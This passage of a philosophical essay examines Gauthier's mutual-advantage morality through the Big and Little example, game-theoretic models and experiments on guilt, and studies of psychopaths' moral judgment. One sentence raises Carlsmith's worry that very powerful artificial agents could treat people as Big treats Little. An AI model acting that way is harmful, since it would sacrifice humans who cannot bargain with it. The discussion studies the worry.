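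He does expect people who cooperate on fair terms to come to care about one another. In a chapter called "The Liberal Individual", he suggests this is most likely when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Carlsmith suggests one way this might happen. Anyone who keeps fair terms has to keep working out what other people want, and she may find it easier to start giving their wishes some weight than to trace each one back to her own advantage.

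Even where this happens, the concern does not extend to the man in the alley. The cellist comes to care about the flautist because they already play together, but nobody has asked the man in the alley to join the orchestra.

### Big and Little

Carlsmith gives a stark version of the problem with two men, Big and Little. Each can make himself one happy day or give the other man two. If neither gives, they get one happy day each, and if both give, they get two each. If only one gives, he gets none and the other gets three. These are the same payoffs as in the postal swap, so if the two men can read each other well, Gauthier's argument implies that both should give.

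But Big can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Three is more than two, so an egoistic Big does so.

Ann can protect herself from a cheat by not sending her goods. Little can't protect himself this way, even if he sees what Big is like, because Big doesn't need him to send anything. Giving in wouldn't protect him either. If he gave Big both days every time and asked for nothing back, Big would get three, which is no more than he gets from the fire.

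The less Little has to offer, the less Big needs to gain from burning him to make it worthwhile. If cooperating with Little is worth 1.1 happy days to Big, Big will burn him for 1.2. If Little has nothing to offer, Big has no reason to consider him at all. Carlsmith worries that very powerful artificial agents might one day be in Big's position, with people in Little's.

John Rawls could reply that Big would never agree to the fire if he didn't know which of the two men he was. But Gauthier's bargainers do know who they are, and an egoist who knows that he is Big will ask why he should care what he would have chosen in ignorance.

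### The Lockean proviso

The Lockean proviso, Gauthier's ban on gaining at other people's expense before a bargain, might seem to protect Little. It compares how each man does with how he would have done if the other had not been there. Without Little, Big would have had one happy day. The fire gives him three happy days at Little's expense, which is the kind of gain the proviso rules out.

Unfortunately for Little, on Carlsmith's reading the proviso binds only people who mean to cooperate with each other, and Big doesn't want to cooperate.

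The proviso also gives strange results when it does apply. In another of Carlsmith's examples, the two men are stranded on an island that grows ten units of fruit. Big takes all of it, then beats Little until he grows a garden that gives Big five more. Later Big offers to stop the beatings if Little will work willingly. Both men would gain, but under the proviso Little should refuse the deal. The bargaining should start from the ten units Big had before the beatings, because he got the other five by making Little worse off.

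Now suppose that the island would have grown twenty units if Big had been alone, because its soil yields less with two people on it. Little's arrival has deprived Big of ten units, and the garden restores only five of them. Big is now only limiting his own loss, which the proviso permits, so the proviso seems to allow the beatings. It's hard to see why a second person's effect on the soil should make the beatings permissible.

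Another of Carlsmith's points supports Uzan-Milofsky's objection that Gauthier assumes some morality at the start. Little can resolve to refuse any deal that starts from the beatings, but Big can just as easily resolve to offer no other kind, and self-interest alone doesn't favour one over the other.

### Animals, future people and severe disability

Big and Little are imaginary, but Gauthier accepted similar conclusions about real beings. In *Applied ethics*, Eggers (2017) quotes his admission that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The German philosopher Peter Stemmer, who defends a theory much like Gauthier's, says the same of future generations and thinks small children would get only partial protection.

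Eggers argues that Gauthier's contract leaves out babies and cows because they lack power. Their inability to sign doesn't exclude them, since the contract is hypothetical and we can ask what a cow would agree to if it could. But people have a self-interested reason to make terms only with those who could harm them, or who could give them something they couldn't get as easily without an agreement. Farmers can take a cow's milk without its consent. People alive now can bury waste that will poison a valley in three hundred years, and the people living there then won't be able to retaliate.

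Some of these beings do have something to offer. A horse treats people who feed it differently from people who don't, and nobody can force affection from a child or a dog. Eggers thinks such relationships can count as cooperation, but only some people want what a horse or a child can give, and the rest would owe them nothing. And what most people get from cows is easier to take than to bargain for.

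G. R. Grice suggested in 1967 that the weak could get protection through third parties who care about them. Parents, for example, would refuse any agreement that let strangers hurt their children. Stemmer objected that an agreement will protect only the interests that everyone shares, and not everyone cares about children. Eggers answers that people can bargain without sharing interests. Two neighbours can trade cherries for pears even if they don't like the same fruit. In the same way, parents could accept a limit on noise that their childless neighbours want, in return for a ban on hitting children. If enough people care about children, they can make an agreement among themselves and enforce it on everyone else.

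This reply works well for children with loving parents and for most dogs, but much less well for an orphan whom nobody loves or a fish that people find ugly. Their protection depends on how many people happen to care about them and on what those people can offer in exchange. The reply also brings back the wrong kind of reason, because someone who kicks a dog would break an agreement with its owner but owe the dog nothing.

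Shane Courtland tried to do without this appeal to affection. He argued that people who hurt the weak show the strong that they can't be trusted, so even an egoist has reason to become someone who doesn't hurt the weak. Violence towards animals is statistically linked to violence towards people, and few of us would leave our children with a man we had just seen torturing a cat. Eggers replies that this evidence comes from people who grew up believing that cruelty to the weak is wrong, so those who are cruel have already shown that they will break a moral rule. In a society that had never had such a rule, cruelty might not predict whether a person keeps his contracts. History seems to support Eggers, since slave traders did business with one another for centuries.

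Eggers thinks that Gauthier's exclusions come from his decision to leave out people's concern for one another. Rules that suit egoists needn't suit people who also care about children and animals, and such people can rationally bargain for what they care about. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, also thinks that such theories can include more than Gauthier supposed. He argues that they can give human persons equal standing in some respects and require decent treatment for many animals, although they may allow some beings more standing than others.

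Including people's concern for others would make the theory much more humane, because people who care about beings with nothing to offer could bargain for their protection. But that protection would depend on the concern, and the bargain doesn't give anybody a reason to start caring. T. M. Scanlon avoids the problem by saying that his contract theory covers only one part of morality, and that the reason not to torture a deer comes from another part. Gauthier can't say this, because he wanted to derive all of morality from rational agreement.

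### What mutual advantage can supply

Suppose Gauthier's argument fully persuades Big, and he starts swapping goods with Ann, his equal. He learns which acts keep their terms and which break them, so he can tell right from wrong at least within their dealings, even if he thinks of cheating as a breach and never as forbidden. If he also comes to prefer keeping his word, as MacIntosh described, the difference between right and wrong will motivate him even when nobody is watching. If he damages one of Ann's parcels, he has good reason to admit it and pay for it, because she might otherwise stop dealing with him.

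Mutual advantage can therefore produce working versions of three of the four capacities in a moral sense, as long as people need one another. But Big could have all three and still burn Little on the way home from Ann's house. He would have broken no agreement and would have to answer to nobody. He would spare Little if he cared about Little for Little's own sake. Dealing with Ann might eventually teach Big to care about her, but it gives him no reason to care about a man he doesn't need.

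## What does guilt add to cooperation?

If Ann could never find out that Big had damaged her parcel, he would do better to keep quiet. Someone prone to guilt might own up anyway, which is good for Ann but hard to explain by natural selection.

Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, contrast guilt with fear and disgust, which are also unpleasant but plainly protect the individual who feels them. Guilt leads people to confess, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves, and it can stop them from taking things they could have taken safely. In mock trials, jurors are more likely to decide that a defendant committed the crime if he displays guilt, especially soon after the crime. After a conviction, the same display usually earns him a lighter sentence. Looking guilty is therefore much riskier for a thief nobody saw than for one caught with the stolen goods.

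Guilt may have evolved through group selection. Groups with many guilt-prone members might have outcompeted other groups even if those members did worse than their less guilt-prone neighbours. Deem and Ramsey think whether this is likely depends on how old guilt is. Before our ancestors could keep track of reputations, a cheat would have lost little by cheating, so guilt would have been a handicap to the individual. Group selection is the likelier explanation if guilt is that old, but if guilt is more recent, it could have spread because it benefited the people who had it. The evidence from other primates doesn't show how old guilt is. Subordinate male macaques that mate while the dominant male is away behave submissively when he comes back, which could be an early form of guilt or just fear of a beating.

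### Guilt as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank offered an explanation based on benefits to the individual. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses blushing as its central example. A blush may give away a lie, but people who need to be trusted can gain a great deal from being known as blushers. Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*. In one example, two people open a restaurant together, and each could cheat the other without being caught. Both would do well if both were honest, but neither will invest without some assurance that the other is honest.

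Guilt could provide this assurance. Suppose that cheating someone who trusted her would make Ann feel as bad as losing 1.5 points. Once Ben's parcel has arrived, keeping her goods is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to her and posting them is worth 2, so she posts them. Ben knows this about her, so he sends his goods. Ann gets 2, while someone who felt no guilt, and whom Ben therefore didn't trust, would get 1. Ann never feels guilty, because the prospect of guilt is enough to make her post the goods.

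This resembles MacIntosh's repair of Gauthier's theory, in which Ann comes to enjoy keeping her word, except that here she keeps it to avoid the pain of guilt. It also helps explain what holds her to her disposition, since she can't decide to stop being prone to guilt on the morning Ben's parcel arrives. Collins (2012) points out in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank explained anger the same way. An angry person will punish a cheat even when it isn't worth the trouble, and people who know this are less likely to cheat him.

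According to Deem and Ramsey, Frank suggested two ways in which guilt could have spread. One was through reputation, since people who would feel guilty about breaking their commitments keep them, and others notice. But reputation depends only on what others can see, so someone who cheated only when it was perfectly safe would have as good a reputation as someone who never cheated. Frank replied that people are poor at resisting temptation because they give more weight to a gain now than to a loss later. Guilt hurts immediately, so it can help them act in their own long-term interest.

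Frank also suggested that guilt shows in the face and body in ways that are hard to fake. If so, Ben could tell what Ann is like without any record of her behaviour, much as Gauthier's translucent agents can with each other. However, guilt has no standard facial expression, unlike joy, fear or anger. People put some trust in signs of guilt, but they are far from proof.

Some cheats would survive even if people could, with effort, judge one another's character perfectly. Suppose checking a stranger's character lowers a person's score by 0.2 points. People who detect a cheat stay at home and get 1 point, while those who trust him get 0. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than a fifth of strangers are cheats. If the share falls below that, people stop checking and cheats do well again. Frank's model also leads to a lasting mixture of honest and dishonest people.

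Deem and Ramsey object that Frank's theory doesn't explain why evolution produced something as elaborate as guilt. In children, guilt appears only with or after the ability to take responsibility for an action, judge it by a standard and feel concern for others. Older emotions such as fear already discouraged antisocial behaviour. Frank could answer that fear disappears when nobody is watching, which is when Ben needs to rely on Ann. This reply seems to explain well what guilt would be useful for, but it doesn't show that guilt evolved for that reason.

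### A model of guilty apology

In Frank's theory, guilt is most useful before anyone does wrong. Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, modelled what it could do afterwards. Their players meet in pairs and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the postal swap. After each round there is a 95 per cent chance of another, so a pair plays 20 rounds on average. In every round, each player has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally doing the opposite of what she intended. There are five strategies:

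- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect.
- Grim-trigger players cooperate until their partner defects, and defect from then on.
- Guilt-prone players do the same, but they apologise whenever they defect, and they go back to cooperating with a partner who apologises.
- Fakers always defect and always apologise for it.

A player loses c points each time she apologizes. A guilt-prone partner always believes an apology from a guilt-prone player, but believes one from a faker with probability p.

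Even rare accidents can undermine cooperation. If two players each slip once in a hundred rounds on average, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one slip in 20 rounds. A single slip ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players, who average about 35 points each over the whole game. Two guilt-prone players average 39.8 each if apologizing doesn't reduce their score, because they apologize and resume cooperating after every slip.

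The danger is that fakers will exploit this willingness to forgive. To see how serious it is, suppose that there are no accidents and that apologies are free. This is a simplification, but it follows from the payoffs that Rosenstock and O’Connor give in their appendix. Two guilt-prone players get 2 points in each of 20 expected rounds, or 40 altogether. A faker gets 1 point in every round, plus 2 more in each round in which his guilt-prone partner trusts him. She trusts him in the first round. She does so again only if the game continues and she believes his apology, which has a probability of 0.95p. He can therefore expect to exploit her for:

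1 + 0.95p + (0.95p)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95p) rounds

His expected total is 20 + 2/(1 − 0.95p).

| Chance that a fake apology works (p) | Rounds of exploitation | Faker's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 23.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 33.8 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |

The faker's total reaches 40 when p is about 0.947. Below that, a few fakers can't displace a population of guilt-prone players, even though apologizing carries no penalty. Bringing back the 1 per cent error rate hardly changes the threshold. Detecting one fake apology in ten is therefore enough to keep fakers out, because a faker has to deceive victims repeatedly.

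Apologies that require a sacrifice deter fakers further. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor 2016), Bob works in a cupcake factory for one cupcake a day. He steals an extra one and offers to clean the entire factory as an apology. The cleaning is worthwhile if he wants to keep the job for life, but not if he means to steal another cupcake tomorrow. In the simplified model, if every fake apology worked, an apology would have to reduce the apologizer's payoff by more than 1 point to deter fakers, because a faker gets 3 points by cheating a trusting partner and would get 2 by cooperating with her.

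A strategy that can keep out a few newcomers may still be unlikely to become common. To find out how likely guilt-proneness was to spread, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Each simulation started from a random mixture of every strategy except grim trigger and let successful strategies spread. Every population moved towards being entirely guilt-prone or entirely defectors. When fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt-proneness won most often if each apology took 0.4 points from the player who made it. When fake apologies worked 90 per cent of the time, it won most often with a deduction of 0.2 points. When they worked less often than that, any deduction made guilt-proneness less likely to spread.

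The appendix helps explain why higher costs can be harmful. A guilt-prone player apologises every time she defects, even when she is retaliating against someone who always defects and never apologises. Again ignoring accidents, she gets 0 in her first round with a defector and 1 − c in each of the expected 19 rounds that follow. In a population of only guilt-prone players and defectors, the guilt-prone do better if they make up more than one-nineteenth of the total and apologies are free. If an apology costs 0.4, they need to make up about a third.

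Rosenstock and O'Connor also added grim-trigger players to the mixture. When apologising reduced a player's payoff only a little, this helped the guilt-prone, because grim-trigger players do more damage to defectors and fakers. When apologising reduced it a lot, the grim-trigger players did so well that guilt-proneness won less often. Guilt-proneness therefore does well in the model when apologising takes little from a player's payoff and players can tell, at least slightly, who is sincere.

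Rosenstock and O'Connor define guilt-proneness by what a guilty person would do, so none of the players in their models feels anything. They accept that an organism could behave altruistically without feeling guilt. They compare guilt with the giraffe's neck, which evolved to reach leaves even though an animal doesn't need a long neck to eat. They ask what could have favoured guilt, given that people have it. They also point out that other strategies can end a spiral of retaliation without an apology, including forgiving some offences and "win-stay, lose-shift".

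The model has two other gaps. The guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving people who apologise, and Rosenstock and O'Connor don't explain how the two came to be combined. The model also assumes that a player always knows when her partner has defected, so it covers guilt over wrongs the victim already knows about, but not the guilt that makes someone confess to a theft nobody has noticed.

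### Should guilt depend on the other player?

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) represent guilt as a running count of a player's offences. When the count reaches her threshold, she takes a penalty, γ, to lower it. The penalty represents self-punishment or an apology, and it doesn't benefit her victim. The game lasts Ω rounds, and a player who cooperates loses c and gives her partner b. Most of the cooperation in the model comes from players who cheat in the first round, take the penalty and cooperate afterwards. They compete with players who cheat without guilt and with players who take the penalty every time but keep cheating.

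Pereira and colleagues first supposed that the reformed cheats feel guilty whatever their partner does. They then go on cooperating with people who cheat them, and guilt-free cheats take over the population however large or small γ is. In another version, they feel guilty only if their partner cooperated or also showed guilt. They can then hold their own against each kind of persistent cheat if:

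c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

If the guilt penalty γ is smaller than c, a cheat does better to keep cheating and feel bad about it than to reform. When two reformed cheats meet, each incurs the penalty once and then gains b − c in every remaining round, so γ must also be smaller than the total of those gains. In a ten-round game with a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 2, γ has to be between 1 and 9.

This condition compares only two strategies at a time. In simulations that included all the strategies, the reformed cheats were the most common type only if γ was between 1 and about 1.5, or between 1 and about 5 when the benefit was 4. Players who tolerate more of their own offences also do worse. If a player overlooks her first three offences in the ten-round game, the upper limit for γ falls from 9 to 6, because fewer rounds are left in which to gain from cooperating.

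In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) deducted points for the effort of noticing whether someone else feels guilty, and let guilt that responds to the partner compete with guilt that doesn't. In a population of 100 where anyone could meet anyone else, responsive guilt could spread if the deduction was small enough. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 1.1, responsive guilt would have the advantage over guilt-free cheats only if the deduction were below about 0.7 points a round. Players with unresponsive guilt did better than those with responsive guilt because they avoided the deduction, but then guilt-free cheats exploited them.

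Guilt and cooperation survived over a much wider range of costs when 900 players were placed on a grid and could deal only with their four neighbours, because guilt-prone players formed clusters that gave them some protection from cheats. On a network of 1,000 players with a few very well-connected members, even unresponsive guilt became common if the benefit of cooperation was 4. These models might describe a village better than a model in which everybody meets everybody.

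But clusters also protect people who cooperate without guilt. When the benefit was 4, guilt-free cooperators were the most common type on the grid over a wide range of costs. Players in this model never defected by accident, so these cooperators never had anything to apologise for, whereas guilt-prone players always started by defecting. The model may therefore understate how useful guilt is for repairing mistakes, but it shows that guilt can be unnecessary where neighbouring cooperators already protect one another.

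Pereira and colleagues say they treat emotions as strategies in abstract games, without any felt quality. In their model, guilt consists of a count, a penalty and a change of behaviour. Harman's B could have all three without feeling guilty if the penalty were the vet's bill for his neighbour's cat.

### What experiments show about people

Some experiments suggest that guilt helps people cooperate much as it does in these models. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite one in which Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au made people feel guilty during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those who had previously been uncooperative then cooperated more, as the reformed cheats do.

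Julle-Daniere, Whitehouse and colleagues also tested how victims react. They made one member of a pair feel guilty, told the other about the wrong, and had them divide a reward. The guilty people tried to make up for what they had done whether or not the victim was a friend. But victims who saw signs of guilt tended to punish the wrongdoer, and they punished close friends who looked guilty more than they punished acquaintances.

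This result doesn't fit well with the idea that guilt evolved to win forgiveness, since looking guilty left the wrongdoers worse off and did not spare them punishment. The experimenters suggest that guilt matters more between close friends, who have more to lose if the friendship breaks down. A victim might punish a friend in order to go on trusting her, and a single division of money wouldn't show whether that happened. Studies of sentencing and of apologies have more often found that visible remorse reduces punishment, so the effect probably depends on the relationship and on what the victim can do.

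In the largest recent experiment, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues asked 7,978 people to make choices that affected someone else (*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, 2025). People who were told the consequences for the other person behaved more generously than those who could avoid finding out. Being observed by strangers made almost no difference. This suggests that people were responding more to a standard of their own than to concern for their reputation, although Molho notes that observers who could remember and act on what they saw might well have a much stronger effect.

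People who were more prone to guilt also responded more to learning that a choice would hurt somebody, which is the main reason to connect the result to guilt. But Molho and colleagues group guilt with internalised norms, and someone who had internalised a norm of fairness should respond to the same information even if she never felt guilty. And if Giner-Sorolla and colleagues are right about the best-known guilt questionnaire, a high score may reflect a desire to put things right more than a tendency to feel bad.

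Economists who study trust often use a narrower idea called guilt aversion. A guilt-averse person dislikes giving someone less than he thinks she expected. A simple version of his utility is:

U = m − θ × max(0, E − x)

Here m is the money he keeps, x is what the other person gets, E is what he thinks she expected, and θ is how much he minds disappointing her. If x is at least E, the second term is zero and he feels no guilt.

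Suppose Ann entrusts £10 to Ben, the experimenter triples it, and Ben can return as much of the £30 as he likes. He thinks she expects £15, and his θ is 1.5. If he returns nothing, he keeps £30 but feels guilt worth £22.50, so his utility is 7.5. If he returns £15, he keeps £15 and feels no guilt, so his utility is 15, and he chooses this option. If his θ were below 1, each pound he kept would be worth more to him than the guilt it caused, and he would return nothing.

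If people have cheated Ann so often that she expects only £5, and Ben knows it, he will return £5 and keep £25 without feeling guilty. Guilt of this kind can support whatever level of honesty people are used to, but it gives nobody a reason to be more honest than that. The formula also treats every disappointment as a wrong. A guilt-averse diner can feel guilty for disappointing a waiter who expects an absurdly large tip, even though the diner has not wronged him. The formula therefore leaves out the self-blame that distinguishes guilt from not wanting to let people down.

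Several experiments have found that people give more when they think the recipient expects more. It is hard to tell whether this belief causes the giving, since someone who has already decided to be generous may assume that everyone expects generosity. Promises are harder still to interpret because they raise the other person's expectations. The promiser may keep a promise to avoid guilt, or simply because he gave his word. The evidence for the second motive has generally been firmer, and B could share that motive.

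### What could take the place of guilt?

Regret would be enough to repair many accidents. If Ann sends Ben an empty box by mistake, she will regret it once she realises he might stop dealing with her, which gives her reason to apologise and send the goods. But if she cares only about herself, she will regret only what turns out badly for her, so she won't regret a successful theft. B's regret covers more because he cares about his neighbour and his promises, so his cooperation depends mostly on that caring.

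Sympathy can stop people from cheating without any self-blame. *Guilt, love, and the behavioral enrichment of Public Choice Theory* (Pingle and Lim, 2021) considers both guilt and love as motives that may help people out of a prisoner's dilemma. The two motives can have different effects. In the postal swap, with the points treated as money, Ann might value each of Ben's points at a fraction s of her own. If he cooperates, she then gets 2 + 2s by cooperating and 3 by cheating. If he cheats, she gets 3s by cooperating and 1 + s by cheating. In both cases, cooperating is better if s is greater than a half.

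So if Ann is sympathetic enough not to cheat an honest partner, she will also keep sending her goods to a cheat. Guilt can be more selective. If she feels guilty only about cheating people who cooperate with her, and the guilt is worth more than 1 point, she will be honest with honest people and still protect herself from cheats. A sympathetic person who was also careful about whom she dealt with could avoid much of this exploitation. Sympathy can also extend to people with nothing to offer, such as Little, whom guilt over broken agreements would not protect.

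A habit is harder to abandon on impulse than a calculation, so a person with honest habits is fairly easy to trust. But habits work best in familiar situations. Someone who has always handed back extra change may never have thought about whether to inflate an expenses claim. Guilt might alert him, but only if he already sees the inflated claim as wrong, and that judgment could alert him without guilt.

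Ann could also adopt a fixed policy of posting her goods to anyone who has posted theirs, apologising after any mistake and sending something extra next time. This is roughly the guilt-prone strategy, and she needs no feelings to carry it out. But a policy she can revise whenever she likes gives Ben little assurance. Gauthier's critics raised the same objection to constrained maximisation.

Ann could solve this by leaving a deposit of 2 points with a third party, who will give it to Ben if she keeps her goods after he has posted his. Cheating him would then leave her with 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 2 for honesty. The deposit has the same effect as guilt, but somebody has to run the scheme and decide who cheated. Ann also has to arrange it in advance, whereas people always have their capacity for guilt. And a deposit doesn't deter cheating that nobody would detect.

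A person without guilt might have more trouble with apologies, because a victim who sees no sign of remorse may think she is faking. Rosenstock and O'Connor tried making apologies harder for fakers than for the guilt-prone, on the assumption that victims demand more from people who don't seem sincere. This made guilt-proneness more likely to spread. Under the same assumption, a sincere person who couldn't show remorse might have to do as much as a faker to apologize.

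This extra loss would be small for someone who rarely does wrong. A player who slips once in a hundred rounds averages 0.2 slips in a 20-round game. If she loses 0.4 points with each apology, where a visibly guilty person would lose none, her average loss is 0.08 points out of about 40. She would lose much more if the victim refused to forgive her whatever she offered, since she would then get 1 point a round instead of 2. Someone who offended often would lose a lot through apologies, which may benefit his victims.

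In the models, guilt lowers the guilty player's payoff without benefiting anyone, so it reduces the pair's total payoff. Payment has one advantage over suffering, because if B pays the vet or gives his neighbour money, she gets something she can use.

Payments and deposits are less effective against undiscovered wrongs, because nobody knows to claim them. Guilt can deter these wrongs when fear of punishment can't. But Molho and colleagues found that people often choose not to learn how their choices affect others, which lets them avoid guilt without behaving any better. Someone who wanted to avoid harming people, and not just to avoid feeling guilty, would have a reason to find out.

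## Can psychopaths tell right from wrong?

Psychopaths, the people clinicians most often describe as lacking guilt, are the obvious human test of whether someone can have a moral sense without it. But they certainly differ from others in many other ways too, as may anyone who feels no guilt, whereas a modeller can remove guilt from a player without changing anything else.

Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, lack of guilt, deceitfulness, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. In 1837 the physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity". In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, named a marked lack of moral sense as a hallmark of the condition. A moral sense includes several capacities, but most of the research concerns only one of them, the ability to tell right from wrong.

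### What the checklist measures

Researchers who work with offenders mainly use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by Robert Hare. A rater interviews the offender for 60 to 90 minutes, reads his file, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a total of 0 to 40. In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012) used the usual cutoffs, counting men who scored 30 or more as psychopaths and men who scored 20 or less as non-psychopaths. When a second rater sat in on eight of their interviews, the two sets of scores agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

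The items form two main groups. Factor 1 covers emotions and dealings with other people, including superficial charm, lying and shallow feelings. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle. Lack of remorse or guilt is an item in Factor 1, so psychopaths lack guilt partly by definition.

A high score on the Psychopathy Checklist is only partly a measure of missing guilt, because the guilt item is worth at most 2 of the 40 points. Four items concern emotional life: lack of guilt, shallow feelings, callousness, and failure to accept responsibility. A man who scored 0 on all four could still reach 32, above the usual cutoff of 30. That would be an extreme case, but conduct does contribute much of real psychopaths' scores. The 20 psychopaths whom Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* averaged 17.0 out of 20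 on Factor 2, which covers antisocial conduct and lifestyle, and 11.4 out of 16 on Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits.

Gilbert Harman's B never feels guilty, but he pays the vet after forgetting to feed his neighbour's cat. A rater might give him 2 for lack of guilt, but he accepts responsibility, cares about people and keeps his promises, so his total would be close to 2. The checklist therefore can't identify people who lack guilt but are otherwise decent, and it wasn't designed to do so.

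Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires on which people rate themselves. A student who scores high compared with others at his university may still be far below 30 on the PCL-R, so results from students are weaker evidence about psychopaths.

### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Some acts seem wrong only because a rule forbids them. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that pulling hair would be fine if she allowed it. Psychologists call offences like talking in class conventional and offences like pulling hair moral. In the moral/conventional task, researchers describe offences of both kinds and ask participants how serious each one is and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it.

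In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths failed this task. Other offenders rated the moral offences as more serious than the conventional ones and less dependent on authority, but the psychopaths rated the two kinds alike. A popular explanation was that psychopaths lack empathy. Someone who doesn't feel for the child whose hair is pulled may not see that her pain is a reason against pulling it, whatever the teacher says.

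However, Koenigs and colleagues point out that Blair's psychopaths rated the moral offences normally and were abnormally severe about the conventional ones. They insisted that breaking a dress code would be wrong even if the authorities had no objection. This mistake was unexpected, because someone who thought that hurting people was merely against the rules should say that it would be fine with permission.

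Perhaps they were trying to make a good impression, since a man in custody has an interest in seeming to respect rules. If he reads about eight moral and eight conventional offences and calls all sixteen wrong under any circumstances, his ratings will be the same for both kinds, even if he understands the difference.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy to choose which kind of offence each act was, so that they could not do well by condemning everything. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well an offender did, but some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped to explain performance, as did some variables unrelated to psychopathy.

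The two versions may also test slightly different abilities. In a forced choice, people learn that there are two kinds of offence and then sort the examples, which someone might manage without using the distinction in daily life. In Blair's version, people had to bring up the distinction themselves. But its stories were written for children, a weakness that Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) note in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*. They add that young people with psychopathic traits seemed to make the opposite mistake from the adults and called most of the offences permissible. It is hard to see why the same lack of feeling would make boys too lenient and men too strict.

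Aharoni and colleagues' result counts heavily against the idea that psychopaths can't see the distinction at all. It doesn't rule out a slight weakness, because a sample of 109 would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about two times in three.

### Killing one to save five

Most of the later studies use sacrificial dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to pull the lever than to push the man, though each act kills one person and saves five. Psychologists call pushing the man a personal harm and pulling the lever an impersonal one. If people refuse to push because the thought horrifies them, psychopaths should be more willing to do it.

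Cima and colleagues gave seven impersonal and fourteen personal dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men who had committed no crime. All three groups accepted more of the impersonal harms than the personal ones, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups. The groups also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but don't care.

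The first half of this conclusion rests on groups of only 14 and 23 people, and a study that small would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about seven times in ten. The second half has even less support, because the experiment didn't measure whether the men cared about their answers. Cima and colleagues inferred their indifference from their crimes and from what was already known about psychopaths.

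Koenigs and colleagues did find differences between 24 psychopaths and 24 non-psychopaths in a Wisconsin prison. The psychopaths accepted 76 per cent of the impersonal harms, compared with 59 per cent for the others. Some of the impersonal cases involved ordinary rule-breaking, such as lying about one's income to save tax. The psychopaths also accepted slightly more of the personal harms, 54 per cent against 46, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

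Koenigs and colleagues attribute Cima's result to a lenient definition of psychopathy, since Cima counted anyone who scored 26 or more on the PCL-R as a psychopath. Ten men in the Wisconsin prison scored between 26 and 29, and they accepted exactly as many impersonal harms as the non-psychopaths did. The explanation is reasonable, but ten men are too few to establish it.

Koenigs and colleagues had predicted that only psychopaths with little anxiety would accept more of the personal harms than non-psychopaths. The twelve least anxious psychopaths accepted 58 per cent, significantly more than the non-psychopaths. The twelve most anxious accepted 49 per cent, which was not significantly more. The two groups of psychopaths did not differ significantly from each other. A significant difference appeared only when the researchers compared the eight least anxious men with the eight most anxious,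 using a test that makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats ten answers from one man as if they came from ten different men.

Both studies also asked "Would you…?" rather than "Would it be wrong to…?". Someone may be willing to steal a library book and still think that stealing it is wrong. Tassy and colleagues (2013) reported that high levels of psychopathic traits alter moral choice but not moral judgment. If that is right, a psychopath who says he would lie to the tax office may still agree that he shouldn't.

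### Does a psychopath care more about the five?

Researchers call the decision to sacrifice one person to save five "utilitarian", because utilitarians judge acts by the total good they do. Many philosophers think it is the correct decision, at least when it only requires pulling a lever. It would be strange if psychopaths made it because they cared more than other people about the total good.

In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane and colleagues (2015) found no sign that people who accept such sacrifices care more about others in general. Approval of the sacrifice had almost no correlation (−0.03) with utilitarian views about real life. Those views were correlated with giving more to charity in a hypothetical choice (0.49).

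Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the usual dilemmas don't show why someone accepts the sacrifice. He may care a lot about the five, or he may not mind killing the one. The utilitarian choice nearly always requires an action, so he may also just prefer doing something to doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng describe a method that separates these possibilities by varying each story.

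In one of the stories, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. The virus kills children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in another. In two further versions, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. In these two versions, the norm requires the director to act.

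The method treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person goes by the consequences. If not, then with probability N, he goes by the moral norm. If neither decides the matter, he does nothing with probability I. His chance of giving the student the deadly drug is therefore:

- when the virus kills: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- when it causes cramps: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

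The table shows three imaginary people, all with an I of 0.5.

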